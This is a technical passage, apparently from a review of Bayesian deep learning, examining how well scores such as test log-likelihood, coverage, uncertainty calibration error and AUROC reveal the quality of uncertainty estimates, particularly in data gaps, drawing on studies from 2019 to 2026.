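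### Ten methods compared with HMC

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, tested whether methods with good scores also approximate the posterior well. They compared ten methods with HMC on problems small enough to plot. Eight were approximate Bayesian methods, including two sampling methods that need less computation than HMC. The other two were dropout and an ensemble. For regression, every network had one hidden layer of 50 ReLUs, the same prior and the true noise level, so only the inference method differed. They ran each method from 20 random starts and kept the run with the highest validation log-likelihood.

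In one task, the outcome was 0.1x³ plus noise with variance 0.25. The 80 training inputs lay between −4 and −1 or between 1 and 4, which left a gap. The 200 test inputs covered −4 to 4, so about a quarter fell in the gap.

HMC gave a much wider prediction in the gap than near the data. Probabilistic backpropagation, which gives each weight its own Gaussian, had an identical mean but far less uncertainty, according to Yao and colleagues. Its log-likelihood was still better, at −0.25 compared with −0.42 for HMC. Seven of the ten other methods also scored better than HMC, all with narrower intervals on average, while the three that scored worse had wider intervals. Coverage was 100% for every method, so it did not distinguish between them.

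The two methods' predicted means must have differed slightly in this experiment, since RMSE was 0.12 for probabilistic backpropagation and 0.18 for HMC. If the predictions are roughly Gaussian, this difference explains at most about 0.04 of the 0.17-nat gap in their log-likelihoods. Noise also seems not to have been added to the test outcomes, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would have kept RMSE near or above 0.5. Leaving out the noise exaggerates the advantage of narrow predictions. In the earlier example with the mean exactly right, it would double the gap in log-likelihood from 0.40 to 0.80 nats, although the narrow prediction scores higher either way.

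A classification task gave a similar result. The training and test points came from two round clusters, one for each class, centred at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). An approximation with a matrix-Gaussian posterior, which allows some correlations between weights, was more certain than HMC across the plane. Yet both had an accuracy of 100% and an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 1.00, meaning that they ranked the two classes perfectly. Their log-likelihoods were −0.00 and −0.02, which Yao and colleagues treat as equal. The clusters are so far apart that nearly every test point was easy to classify, and hardly any fell where the two posteriors differed.

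### When the scores do track quality

Yao and colleagues designed another regression task, in which the prior favours functions that vary about as much as the true function. The outcome was −(1 + x) sin(1.2x) plus noise with variance 0.04. Of the 82 training inputs, 80 lay between −6 and −2 or between 2 and 6, and only two lay in the gap between, which made up a third of the test range. The table shows HMC and five of the methods, with their log-likelihoods on the cubic task for comparison.

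| Method | RMSE | Log-likelihood | Coverage of 95% interval | Average width | Log-likelihood on the cubic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.85 | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 | −0.42 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | 1.18 | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 | −0.53 |
| Ensemble | 0.90 | −6.65 | 84% | 1.50 | −0.27 |
| Black-box α-divergence | 1.86 | −5.41 | 78% | 6.57 | −0.48 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2.33 | −41.12 | 46% | 1.67 | −0.45 |
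| Probabilistic backpropagation | 2.92 | −106.78 | 32% | 0.81 | −0.25 |

On this task, the scores broadly match the plots. HMC has the lowest RMSE and nearly the best log-likelihood. Bayes by Backprop, a form of MFVI, does badly on all three scores. Probabilistic backpropagation had the best log-likelihood on the cubic task but has the worst here.

The interval widths explain the reversal. Noise alone would give a 95% interval 1.96 wide on the cubic task and 0.78 wide on this one. The intervals from probabilistic backpropagation were 2.01 and 0.81 wide, so almost none of the width in either task came from uncertainty about the function. For Gaussian predictions, this corresponds to an average MI of no more than about 0.05 bits. The method was just as overconfident on the cubic task, but its mean prediction was accurate there.

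The scores were not fully reliable even on the task designed to suit them. Black-box α-divergence, a variational method with a different measure of fit, had a better log-likelihood than the ensemble, even though its RMSE was twice as high and its intervals were more than four times as wide. Stochastic gradient HMC, which estimates gradients from small batches of data, had a slightly better log-likelihood than HMC, even though it tends to overestimate uncertainty.

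A harder classification task also revealed the matrix-Gaussian posterior's overconfidence. The training data covered only part of each class's distribution, while the test data covered all of it. The matrix-Gaussian posterior had the highest accuracy of any method, 86% against 83% for HMC, but the worst log-likelihood, −2.36 against −0.34. Log-likelihood can therefore reveal overconfidence that accuracy does not, if the test data include inputs on which the overconfident predictions are wrong.

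The study's main conclusion is that such scores often "conflate bad models with bad inference". A prior that allows functions that vary more than the true one makes the exact posterior too wide in a gap in the data. An approximation that underestimates the posterior's uncertainty may then partly cancel the prior's error and score better than exact inference. On the cubic task, HMC scored worse because it followed the prior faithfully. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell whether a method won because its posterior was better or because two errors offset each other. The study used only toy problems, but they suited this question because the reference posterior was available and the predictions were easy to plot.

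### Why random test splits rarely reach the gaps

Both regression tasks above had test inputs in the gap by design, but standard benchmarks do not. The most widely used benchmarks come from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets on subjects such as house prices, concrete strength and yacht design. The usual procedure, which Sluijterman and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Hernández-Lobato and Adams, is to randomly assign 90% of the examples to training and 10% to testing, repeat this 20 times, and report the average RMSE and log-likelihood.

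With a random split, training and test examples come from the same distribution. Take a region fixed in advance, and let q be the probability that an example falls in it. The probability that a test example falls there although none of the n training examples did is

q(1 − q)ⁿ

This probability is largest when q is about 1/n, where it reaches about 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. With 1,000 training examples it is at most 0.04%, or one test example in 2,700. A region likely to contain test examples is also likely to contain training examples.

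A few test points in a gap would hardly change the average anyway. Suppose 1% of test points fall in a gap where the narrow prediction from the earlier table is wrong by 1. The network's log-likelihood is 1.20 nats lower at each of those points than with the wide prediction, but its average over the whole test set is only 0.012 nats lower. If its intervals cover 95% of outcomes elsewhere, overall coverage is still about 94%.

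Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore built a version of the benchmark that tests predictions in gaps in the training data. For each input variable, they created a "gap split" by sorting the examples by that variable, removing the middle third for testing and training on the rest. They compared MFVI with an ordinary single network and with the linearised Laplace approximation, which makes predictions using a linear approximation of the network around its trained weights. They also ran variational inference with a full covariance matrix, which allows correlations between all the weights.

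The table shows average log-likelihoods for two datasets, one on building energy efficiency and one on ship propulsion. All the networks had one hidden layer of 50 units. The single network and MFVI used ReLUs, and the other methods used the smooth tanh function.

| Method | Energy, random split | Energy, gap split | Naval, random split | Naval, gap split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −1.02 | −67.8 | 5.75 | −886 |
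| MFVI | −0.75 | −42.4 | 6.04 | −1,962 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |
| Full-covariance variational inference | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.2 |

On the random splits, MFVI did as well as or better than a single network. On the naval gap splits, its log-likelihood fell by almost 2,000 nats. Under a Gaussian prediction, an error of k standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by k²/2 nats, so the drop is equivalent to every prediction being wrong by about 63 standard deviations. The naval results varied a lot between splits, with a standard error of 448 for MFVI, but the drop is too large to be chance. The result was less extreme with tanh units, at −385, and with a second hidden layer in the ReLU network, at −1,119.

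Full-covariance variational inference scored poorly on the random splits, probably because it was hard to optimize, so anyone choosing by this standard benchmark would have rejected it. Yet it was the best of the four methods in the table on the naval gaps. Foong and colleagues recommend linearised Laplace because it was the only method that did well on the random splits and did not fail catastrophically on the gap splits, although its score still fell sharply, from 6.40 to −15.7.

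On the other seven datasets, MFVI and linearised Laplace performed about equally well on the gap splits. On a set of wine ratings, MFVI scored −0.96 with either kind of split. These results do not show that MFVI was suitably uncertain in the gaps, because log-likelihood penalises overconfidence only where the mean prediction is wrong, and a smooth curve through the outer data may predict the middle third quite well. Removing the middle third of one variable may also leave few real gaps if the other variables carry much of the same information. A good score on a gap split is therefore only weak evidence against overconfidence, though a bad score is strong evidence of it.

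Random splits are still common. For example, *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses random 80/20 splits of the UCI datasets and reports the coverage and width of 95% intervals as evidence that its uncertainty estimates are reliable.

### Coverage that is right only on average

Coverage depends less on accuracy than log-likelihood does, but it has a similar weakness because intervals that are too wide in one place can offset intervals that are too narrow in another. Sluijterman and colleagues show this with 250 training points that cluster around two values, with few in between. They compare Monte Carlo dropout with the bootstrap, which trains each network on a random resample of the data.

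Dropout's prediction intervals came closer to the 80% coverage target than the bootstrap's (83.1% versus 86.8%), but prediction intervals combine noise with uncertainty about the function. The bootstrap intervals for the function alone widened where data were scarce, as they should, while the dropout intervals narrowed there and widened near the clusters. In 100 repetitions, both methods had reasonable coverage, yet dropout's intervals for the function were unreliable throughout the sparse region.

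If the noise is much larger than the uncertainty about the function, it largely hides errors in the epistemic estimate, because prediction intervals can have almost perfect coverage whatever that estimate is. In Monte Carlo dropout, the user can also tune the noise level, so it is easy to reach a chosen coverage on data similar to the training data. Calibration scores that sort predictions into bins provide a more detailed check, but they too depend on which inputs are in the test set.

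Sluijterman and colleagues recommend simulating many datasets from a known function and measuring coverage separately at each input. To keep the inputs realistic, one can fit a random forest to a real dataset, treat its predictions as the truth and generate new outcomes from them. The method requires training the model many times, and its results depend on how closely the simulation resembles the real problem. But it tests the estimate of epistemic uncertainty directly, which is impossible with a single set of noisy outcomes.

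### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Sheinkman and Wade (2025) compared HMC with MFVI on a noisy curve in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, and their results only partly match this pattern. In one experiment, they trained on the middle of the input range and tested on the outer parts. HMC with ReLUs generally had the lower RMSE, but its intervals contained almost none of the true function. MFVI had better coverage, and with very wide networks it did best overall.

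This reverses the usual ranking of the two methods. Sheinkman and Wade suspect that the HMC samples had not explored the posterior properly, a known problem in larger networks, so the result is not good evidence that exact inference is overconfident. It is a reason not to assume that any HMC run gives the correct answer, and it shows again that low prediction error can accompany extreme overconfidence. Sheinkman and Wade left out test log-likelihood because a high value does not guarantee an accurate posterior.

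Sampling has become practical for much larger networks. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that it now takes about as much computation as ordinary training and gives better predictions and uncertainty estimates than MFVI, the Laplace approximation or deep ensembles. On a small regression problem, a deep ensemble needed 35 members to match the log-likelihood of a single sampling chain. On a vision transformer with 22 million weights, sampling and a deep ensemble both reached 77% accuracy, but sampling had the better log-likelihood (−0.77 against −0.99).

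These results are good evidence of better predictions on data like the test data, but they provide little evidence about how much samples disagree in regions with no data. Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee that sampling has converged in a large network, and they call for better ways to check. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026), which proposes a sampling method, also warns that a high log-likelihood need not mean a faithful posterior, and it reports log-likelihood alongside other scores.

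Some recent papers on sampling use a version of log-likelihood that makes the problem worse. *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* (2026) and *Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2026) compute the log-likelihood separately for each posterior sample and then average the results, instead of averaging the predictions first. With Gaussian noise of variance s² and function variance v, the score for an outcome y is

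−½ ln(2πs²) − [(y − m)² + v] / (2s²)

Each unit of function variance lowers this log-likelihood score by 1/(2s²) nats, regardless of the error in the mean. With s² = 0.25 and a function variance of v = 1, the reduction is 2 nats. For a given mean, a posterior with no spread, and therefore zero MI, scores best. *Conditional Diffusion Sampling* uses this score because samples from the exact posterior are unavailable, but a sampler could improve its score by missing most of the posterior.

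Hill (2026), in *Exact Global MCMC with Denoising Diffusion*, repeated this kind of evaluation on a BNN with 550 weights and found no statistically significant difference between any two methods. Hill's main test instead compared the posterior densities of the samples with those from long reference runs. The lack of a difference in log-likelihood does not prove that the score is insensitive, because simple local sampling already covered this posterior well and the methods may have produced similar samples.

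Simple plots still reveal the kind of failure Yao and colleagues described. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, trained an ensemble of ten networks on a synthetic regression problem. The ensemble's uncertainty collapsed between the clusters of training data, while the uncertainty of networks with a prior placed directly on functions did not.

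### What if the user only wants good predictions?

One objection is that few users care about the exact posterior, so they should use an approximation if it predicts better than exact inference. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) partly agree in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* They explain that log-likelihood estimates how close the predictive distribution is to the process that generated the data, as measured by KL divergence, so it is a sensible score when that closeness is the goal. Many arguments for the exact posterior also assume that the model is correct, which is rarely true in practice.

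But an approximation that predicts the data better isn't necessarily closer to the posterior, or vice versa. In one of their examples, the noise grows with the input but the model assumes constant noise. They took an almost exact approximation to the posterior for a straight line and artificially widened it. Log-likelihood rose because the extra spread made up for noise that the model had left out. In the version with the highest log-likelihood, the 95% interval for the slope had grown from [0.63, 1.07] to [−0.29, 1.99], so it included zero, which the exact posterior clearly ruled out. A milder form of the effect appeared even with a correct model and ten data points.

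The posterior with the highest log-likelihood was too narrow on the cubic task and too wide here. Assuming that high-scoring methods are always overconfident would therefore not correct for the bias.

Users who care only about prediction still have to decide which errors matter. Deshpande and colleagues fitted two Gaussian processes to a noisy sine wave. One followed the wave and had an RMSE of 0.36, but its noise variance was fixed far too high. The other reverted to a flat line and had an RMSE of 0.74, but its log-likelihood was better. A user who needs accurate point predictions should choose the model that follows the wave.

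The objection is sound when future inputs will resemble the test inputs, but it is much weaker in regions without data, where the test set provides little evidence of how good the predictions are. On the cubic task, the true function stays between −0.1 and 0.1 throughout the gap, so a user who knew this would reasonably prefer the narrow prediction. But probabilistic backpropagation was not given this information, and its predictions were equally confident on the sine task, where they were badly wrong.

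The objection also fails when the user wants the MI itself, for example to decide where to collect more data. Suppose two networks make Gaussian predictions with the same mean, but the first has a function variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, and the second has these values swapped. Both predictions have a total variance of 1.25, so squared error, log-likelihood and coverage are identical for any single outcome, even inside a gap. Yet MI is 1.16 bits for the first network and 0.16 bits for the second. Repeated measurements at the same input, which ordinary test sets rarely contain, would distinguish the networks because the outcomes should vary around a common value with a variance of 0.25 if the first is right and 1 if the second is.

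## What does a low uncertainty calibration error prove?

The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) groups predictions by their reported uncertainty and measures how closely that uncertainty matches the observed error in each group. A low UCE means that the two match on average within these groups, for inputs like those in the test set. It provides little evidence about regions that the test set rarely reaches. If the reported uncertainty is mutual information, a correct value can raise the UCE.

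### How to calculate the score

UCE is a variant of the expected calibration error (ECE), a widely used calibration score for classifiers. ECE sorts test inputs into bins by confidence, the probability the network assigns to its predicted class. It compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. If a bin's average confidence is 0.8 and the network is right on 80% of its inputs, the bin adds nothing to the error.

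Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) replaced confidence with uncertainty and accuracy with error. For a classifier with C classes, the calculation has four steps:

1. Average the predictions of the posterior samples and take the entropy of the average.
2. Divide the entropy by log C, so that it lies between 0 and 1.
3. Sort the test inputs by this value into M bins of equal width.
4. In each bin, take the absolute difference between the share of wrong answers and the average uncertainty. Average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of inputs.

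For N test inputs and bins B₁ to B_M, this gives

UCE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · | err(Bₘ) − uncert(Bₘ) |

If uncertainty were defined as 1 minus confidence, UCE would equal ECE, because the error rate is 1 minus accuracy. The two can differ when uncertainty is measured by normalised entropy. Suppose a network gives one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on every input and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its normalised entropy is 0.47 and its error rate is 0.10, so its UCE is 0.37.

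Laves and colleagues acknowledge that entropy need not match the error rate, but argue that less uncertain predictions should still be wrong less often. That is a reason to expect entropy and the error rate to rise together, but a low UCE requires them to be nearly equal.

They also define a classwise version, which calculates UCE for each class and averages the results. This prevents overconfidence about one class from cancelling underconfidence about another.

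For regression, uncertainty calibration error compares predicted variance with squared error, instead of entropy with the error rate. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* that this version has no upper limit and depends on the scale of the outcome. Converting outcomes from metres to centimetres multiplies the calibration error by 10,000, so no fixed value counts as low.

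### Why rare regions barely affect the score

Suppose a network reports an uncertainty of 0.05 for every input in a test set of 1,000. Its error rate is 5% on 990 of them and 50% on the other 10, which lie in a gap in the training data.

All the inputs fall in the same bin. The bin's error rate is (990 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.50) / 1,000 = 0.0545, so UCE is 0.0045. In the gap, the discrepancy is 0.45, a hundred times as large. If no test inputs were in the gap, UCE would be zero.

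Finer bins would not help, because the 10 inputs make up 1% of the test set and would still contribute 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045 in a bin of their own. Chance alone can also produce a score this size, since the standard error of the observed error rate is about 0.007 for 1,000 inputs.

Errors can also cancel completely. If the network reported 0.0545 everywhere, UCE would be zero, although it would be slightly underconfident near the data and far too confident in the gap. In general, a network can get a perfect score by reporting its average error rate for every input, even though a user could not tell from this uncertainty which predictions to doubt. The classwise version does not solve the problem, because each class can contain both common and rare regions.

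### Why correct mutual information can score badly

Researchers also calculate UCE for MI by substituting MI for predictive entropy, but MI doesn't measure the error rate. If every network sampled from the posterior gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, MI is correctly zero, but the predictions are still wrong half the time, so the discrepancy between MI and the error rate is 0.5.

An incorrect MI can score much better than a correct one. If two posterior samples predict 0.9 and 0.1 for the same coin, MI is 0.531 bits and the discrepancy is only 0.031. This network therefore scores better than the other network, whose samples agree on the coin's true probability.

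The table shows the discrepancies for a network that knows the true probabilities of two classes.

| True probability of the likelier class | Error rate | Predictive entropy (bits) | Correct MI (bits) | Discrepancy for entropy | Discrepancy for MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.01 |

Both measures are exactly right in every row, but neither scores zero. MI has the smaller discrepancy in the last two rows, but this is not evidence that it is the better measure.

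The same problem arises in regression. If the network has learned the function exactly and the noise variance is 0.25, the epistemic variance should be zero, but the expected squared error is 0.25. Only the total variance should match the expected squared error.

### How recalibration lowers the score

A low UCE may also result from recalibration, which adjusts the reported uncertainty after training to fit held-out data. Laves and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T, considerably reduced UCE.

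Temperature scaling changes MI without changing what the network has learned. If two samples predict 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 moves the predictions to 0.75 and 0.25, and MI falls from 0.531 to 0.189 bits. If all the samples predict 0.95 in a region without data, the same temperature moves them to 0.81, which raises predictive entropy but leaves MI at zero.

For regression, *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) describes a method that multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one factor s. With m held-out examples, the best factor under a Gaussian model satisfies

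s² = (1/m) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where ŷᵢ is the prediction and σᵢ the original standard deviation. If a network reports a standard deviation of 0.1 both near the data and in a gap, a factor of 2 raises both to 0.2. The gap still looks no more uncertain than anywhere else. If the factor applies to the noise as well as to the uncertainty about the function, MI does not change at all, because it depends only on the ratio of the two variances.

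The choice of score also affects whether recalibration appears to help. Wibbeke and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on 16 real datasets and applied four recalibration methods. In nearly every case, at least one score improved while another got worse.

They then distorted perfectly calibrated simulated predictions in known ways. UCE was among the more reliable scores in the most complex test, which altered both the predicted means and the standard deviations. This is good evidence that UCE can detect miscalibration that extends throughout a dataset. None of the distortions was confined to a small region, so the test does not show that UCE can detect overconfidence in a gap.

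### Three studies of radio galaxies

Astronomers have used UCE to evaluate BNNs that sort radio galaxies into two types. The jets of type I galaxies are brightest near the centre, while those of type II end in bright spots far from it. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification*, Mohan, Scaife and colleagues (2022) used MFVI to train networks with four different priors on 584 images that experts had classified confidently. They tested the networks on 104 other images.

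The table gives the classwise uncertainty calibration error (UCE) in percent for each measure. The Laplace prior is sharply peaked at zero and favours networks with many small weights. It is unrelated to the Laplace approximation.

| Prior on the weights | Test error | UCE, predictive entropy | UCE, MI | UCE, expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 14.5% | 30.5 | 21.9 | 25.5 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 12.9% | 19.9 | 18.9 | 16.9 |
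| Laplace | 11.6% | 9.7 | 16.4 | 10.8 |
| Mixture of two Laplace distributions | 17.3% | 21.0 | 26.1 | 17.7 |

Mohan and colleagues conclude that the Laplace prior gives the best-calibrated uncertainty. It has the lowest UCE for all three measures, but the test set is very small. With ten bins per class, for example, a bin would hold about five galaxies on average, so one more mistake could change its error rate by 20 percentage points.

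MI has the lowest UCE of the three measures under the Gaussian prior but the highest under both Laplace priors. UCE compares MI with an error rate that MI should not match, so this result does not mean that the Gaussian prior gives a better estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Two changes to the calculation make the MI values even harder to interpret. Mohan and colleagues measured the error for each galaxy as the share of posterior samples that gave the wrong class. They also doubled the average error in each bin, because random guessing between two classes is wrong only half the time. For a known fair coin flip, doubling removes the gap between the error and predictive entropy but widens the gap between the error and MI from 0.5 to 1.

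They also applied min-max normalisation, which rescales each uncertainty measure to the range 0 to 1. If the minimum and maximum come from the test set, as is usual, MI values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do values of 0, 0.001 and 0.002. A network whose MI is a hundred times too small everywhere would then get the same UCE as one whose MI is right.

A low average error can hide a confident mistake on an individual galaxy. The network classified one type II galaxy as type I with an MI of only 0.02 nats. For the four galaxies with the highest predictive entropy, MI was between 0.14 and 0.27 nats. The misclassified galaxy had extra bright components, and Mohan and colleagues consider its label somewhat ambiguous.

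Tests on other galaxies gave better support for MI. MI was generally higher for 49 galaxies that experts had classified with less confidence. For 30 hybrids, which look like type I on one side and type II on the other, the median MI was above the upper quartile for ordinary test galaxies. But expected entropy also rose in both groups, so these results do not show that the decomposition separated the two kinds of uncertainty correctly.

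The follow-up study, *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (Mohan and Scaife, 2024), compared five inference methods but reported UCE only for predictive entropy. They left out MI and expected entropy because both depend on the choice of model and on how separable the classes are, which makes them hard to interpret with so few galaxies. They also cited the argument by Wimmer and colleagues that the additive decomposition does not hold when data are limited.

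The first reason is sound, and the differences between priors in the earlier study are consistent with it. The second is too strong. The sum is an identity that holds regardless of how much data there is, so only the meaning of its two parts is in doubt.

HMC and MFVI had a UCE of about 12 to 15, compared with 24 to 26 for the Laplace approximation, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. These figures are for total uncertainty, not for how each method divides it into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

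A third study gives a practical example of how little a low UCE can prove. In *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies*, Mohan and Scaife (2025) trained the same kind of network with an optimiser that accounts for the geometry of the weight distribution. The network's UCE was 8.4, compared with 14.8 for HMC, and its test error was also lower.

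They then used a score based on the networks' logits to try to detect images from a radio telescope with a different resolution and sensitivity. Unlike HMC, the new method could not reliably separate these images from the original test images. The test did not involve MI, and the new method's UCE varied considerably between runs. Even so, the new method had the best average calibration on familiar images but was worse than HMC at recognising unfamiliar ones.

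### Why the epistemic part looked worse for magnetic materials

*Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (Wager, Moustafa and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo dropout to predict the Curie temperature, above which a material loses its permanent magnetism. The paper splits the predicted variance into an aleatoric and an epistemic part and tests each separately.

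Their score was the average gap between the stated and observed coverage of prediction intervals, not UCE. The table shows averages over ten random splits of the data.

| Uncertainty used for the intervals | Average spread (kelvin) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 122.8 | 0.039 |
| Aleatoric | 117.4 | 0.055 |
| Epistemic | 35.6 | 0.256 |

Wager and colleagues conclude that the total and aleatoric estimates are well calibrated, while the epistemic estimate performs poorly and is overconfident. But they compared the intervals with measured temperatures, which include noise. Epistemic uncertainty leaves out noise by definition, so intervals based on it alone should be too narrow.

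A calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the errors are Gaussian and the network's estimates of both parts are exactly right. The epistemic spread is about 0.29 times the total spread, so an interval meant to contain 95% of the measurements would contain only 43%. If r is the ratio of the two spreads, the average gap over all coverage levels is

½ − (2/π) arctan(r)

With r = 0.29, this is 0.32. So a perfectly correct epistemic estimate could have a higher calibration error than the 0.256 Wager and colleagues found. The two numbers are only roughly comparable, because the real errors were not exactly Gaussian and the spread varied between materials. But their result is not evidence that the epistemic estimate was wrong.

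The random forest in the same study supports this reading. Its uncertainty was the spread among its members, which also left out noise, and its calibration error was almost the same, at 0.254. Yet when Wager and colleagues discarded the most uncertain predictions first, the error on the remaining predictions fell faster for the random forest than for the other models. They found this surprising given its poor calibration, but intervals can be too narrow everywhere and still be widest where errors are largest.

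None of this shows that the dropout network's epistemic estimate was right. In the magnetisation task, discarding predictions in order of epistemic uncertainty, highest first, lowered the error only at the start. The error rose again over the last 40% of the data discarded. This suggests a problem with the estimate but doesn't prove it, because noise also affects which predictions have large errors.

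### Can one calibrate epistemic uncertainty directly?

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a calibration test specifically for epistemic uncertainty. The test applies to binary classification and measures epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the sampled predictions instead of MI.

Take all the inputs for which the sampled networks give the same set of predictions φ, with mean m and variance V. Let r be the true frequency of the positive class among these inputs. The network is epistemically calibrated if the variance equals the average squared distance of the predictions from r:

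E[(r − φ)²] = V

Ordinary calibration requires only that the average prediction match the observed frequency among all inputs with the same average. Suppose two networks predict 0.4 and 0.8 for one group of inputs, and 0.55 and 0.65 for another group of the same size. The average prediction is 0.6 in both groups. If the true frequency is 0.5 in the first group and 0.7 in the second, the frequency across both is also 0.6, so ordinary calibration is perfect. Epistemic calibration fails because the average prediction is wrong in each group.

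To measure such failures, Hoarau defines the expected epistemic calibration error. It sorts test inputs into bins according to the predictions of all K networks. For each bin B, let a be the share of positive outcomes, cₖ the average prediction of network k, and V_B the average variance. The score is

Σ_B (|B| / N) · | (1/K) Σₖ (a − cₖ)² − V_B |

Hoarau proves that this estimate approaches the exact error as the numbers of test inputs, networks and bins grow.

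The definition seems to test whether the variance has the right size, but a step in Hoarau's own proof shows that it does not:

E[(r − φ)²] = (r − m)² + V

Subtracting V leaves only (r − m)², so the exact score measures the error of the average prediction within each group. If the networks in the example disagreed half as much, they would predict 0.5 and 0.7 for the first group and 0.575 and 0.625 for the second. The variance would fall to a quarter of its value, but the score would still be 0.01. An ensemble can therefore be far too confident about its probabilities without any change in the exact score.

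The main theorem is that if a network is epistemically calibrated, the spread of its sampled predictions gives no information about the outcome beyond what the average prediction gives. Hoarau calls this an impossibility theorem because the spread cannot then also reveal the kind of bias that Jiménez and colleagues describe. The theorem makes sense for a single outcome, because if the average prediction is 0.6, the best forecast is 0.6 whether or not the samples agree. This is also why single outcomes cannot show whether the spread is the right size.

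Hoarau tested the score on CIFAR-10, split into ten tasks of the form "airplane or not". The table gives the range over the ten tasks for methods that produce a set of sampled predictions. DropConnect is like dropout but switches off individual connections instead of units.

| Method | ECE | Epistemic calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| DropConnect | 0.01–0.03 | 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.01–0.02 | 0.00–0.01 |
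| Deep ensemble | 0.01–0.04 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Laplace approximation, last layer only | 0.03–0.07 | 0.01 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.01–0.19 | 0.00–0.24 |
| Random forest | 0.01–0.04 | 0.03–0.04 |

The random forest had the highest average epistemic calibration error of these methods, although its ECE was similar to the deep ensemble's. Bayesian logistic regression had the second highest average. Its error rounded to zero in nine of the ten tasks and was high only for trucks, where its ECE was also high. Hoarau attributes the high average to the model's linear decision boundaries, but it looks more like the result of one failed fit than a general weakness.

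The random forest's result may partly come from the binning. Suppose a bin contains two inputs, and two networks predict 0.4 and 0.6 for the first and 0.6 and 0.4 for the second. Each network averages 0.5 over the bin, so if half the outcomes are positive, the squared distance is zero. The average variance is 0.01, so the score is 0.01 even though the average prediction is exactly right. Hoarau used 100 bins for a forest of 100 trees, so the trees could easily disagree in different ways on inputs in the same bin. This extra penalty grows with disagreement, so ensembles whose members agree too much can get better scores.

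The score also depends on where the test inputs lie. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, suppose every network predicts a probability of 0.05 for the positive class everywhere, but the true frequency of that class is 5% near the data and 50% in the gap. All the inputs have the same set of predictions, and their average true frequency is 0.0545, so the exact score is (0.0545 − 0.05)², or about 0.00002. The score would be zero if no test inputs were in the gap.

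## What does a high AUROC prove?

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) depends only on how a score orders the test inputs. A high AUROC proves that the score usually ranks one group of these inputs above another. It does not prove that mutual information (MI) is large enough anywhere, or that MI rises in regions the test inputs miss. Uncertainty calibration error does take size into account, because it compares the size of an uncertainty value with the error rate.

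If one group is labelled positive and the other negative, AUROC is the share of all positive-negative pairs in which the positive case has the higher score. Ties count as half. If the positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and the negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, the positive case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1, random scores give about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the order is mostly reversed.

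AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of positives flagged against the share of negatives flagged as the threshold for flagging falls.

### Three uses of the same score

Papers on BNNs report AUROC for three different tasks.

| Task | Positive cases | Negative cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the class | Inputs of one class | Inputs of the other class | Predicted probability of the positive class |
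| Detecting errors | Inputs the network gets wrong | Inputs it gets right | An uncertainty measure |
| Detecting OOD inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Familiar inputs | Usually MI or another epistemic measure |

AUROC for class predictions depends only on the predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of the posterior samples. Two samples that predict 0.9 and 0.1 therefore give an input the same rank as two that both predict 0.5, although only the first pair disagrees. This is how the overconfident matrix-Gaussian posterior could match HMC's AUROC of 1.00.

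MI can be correct and still do no better than chance at detecting errors. Suppose every posterior sample of a network predicts the true probabilities for 1,000 inputs. The answer is certain for 500 of them, and the other 500 are fair coin flips, of which the network gets 250 wrong. MI is correctly zero for every input, so each wrong prediction ties with each correct one and the AUROC is 0.5. Predictive entropy is 1 bit for the coin flips and zero elsewhere, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. If the samples wrongly disagreed about the coin flips, with some predicting 0.9 and others 0.1, MI would also score 0.83.

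Total uncertainty is a better choice than epistemic uncertainty for selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when it is too uncertain. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) prove that the average loss is lowest when the model ranks inputs by expected loss, and the model's own estimate of that loss is its total uncertainty. They therefore question the common practice of judging epistemic measures by how well they pick out errors.

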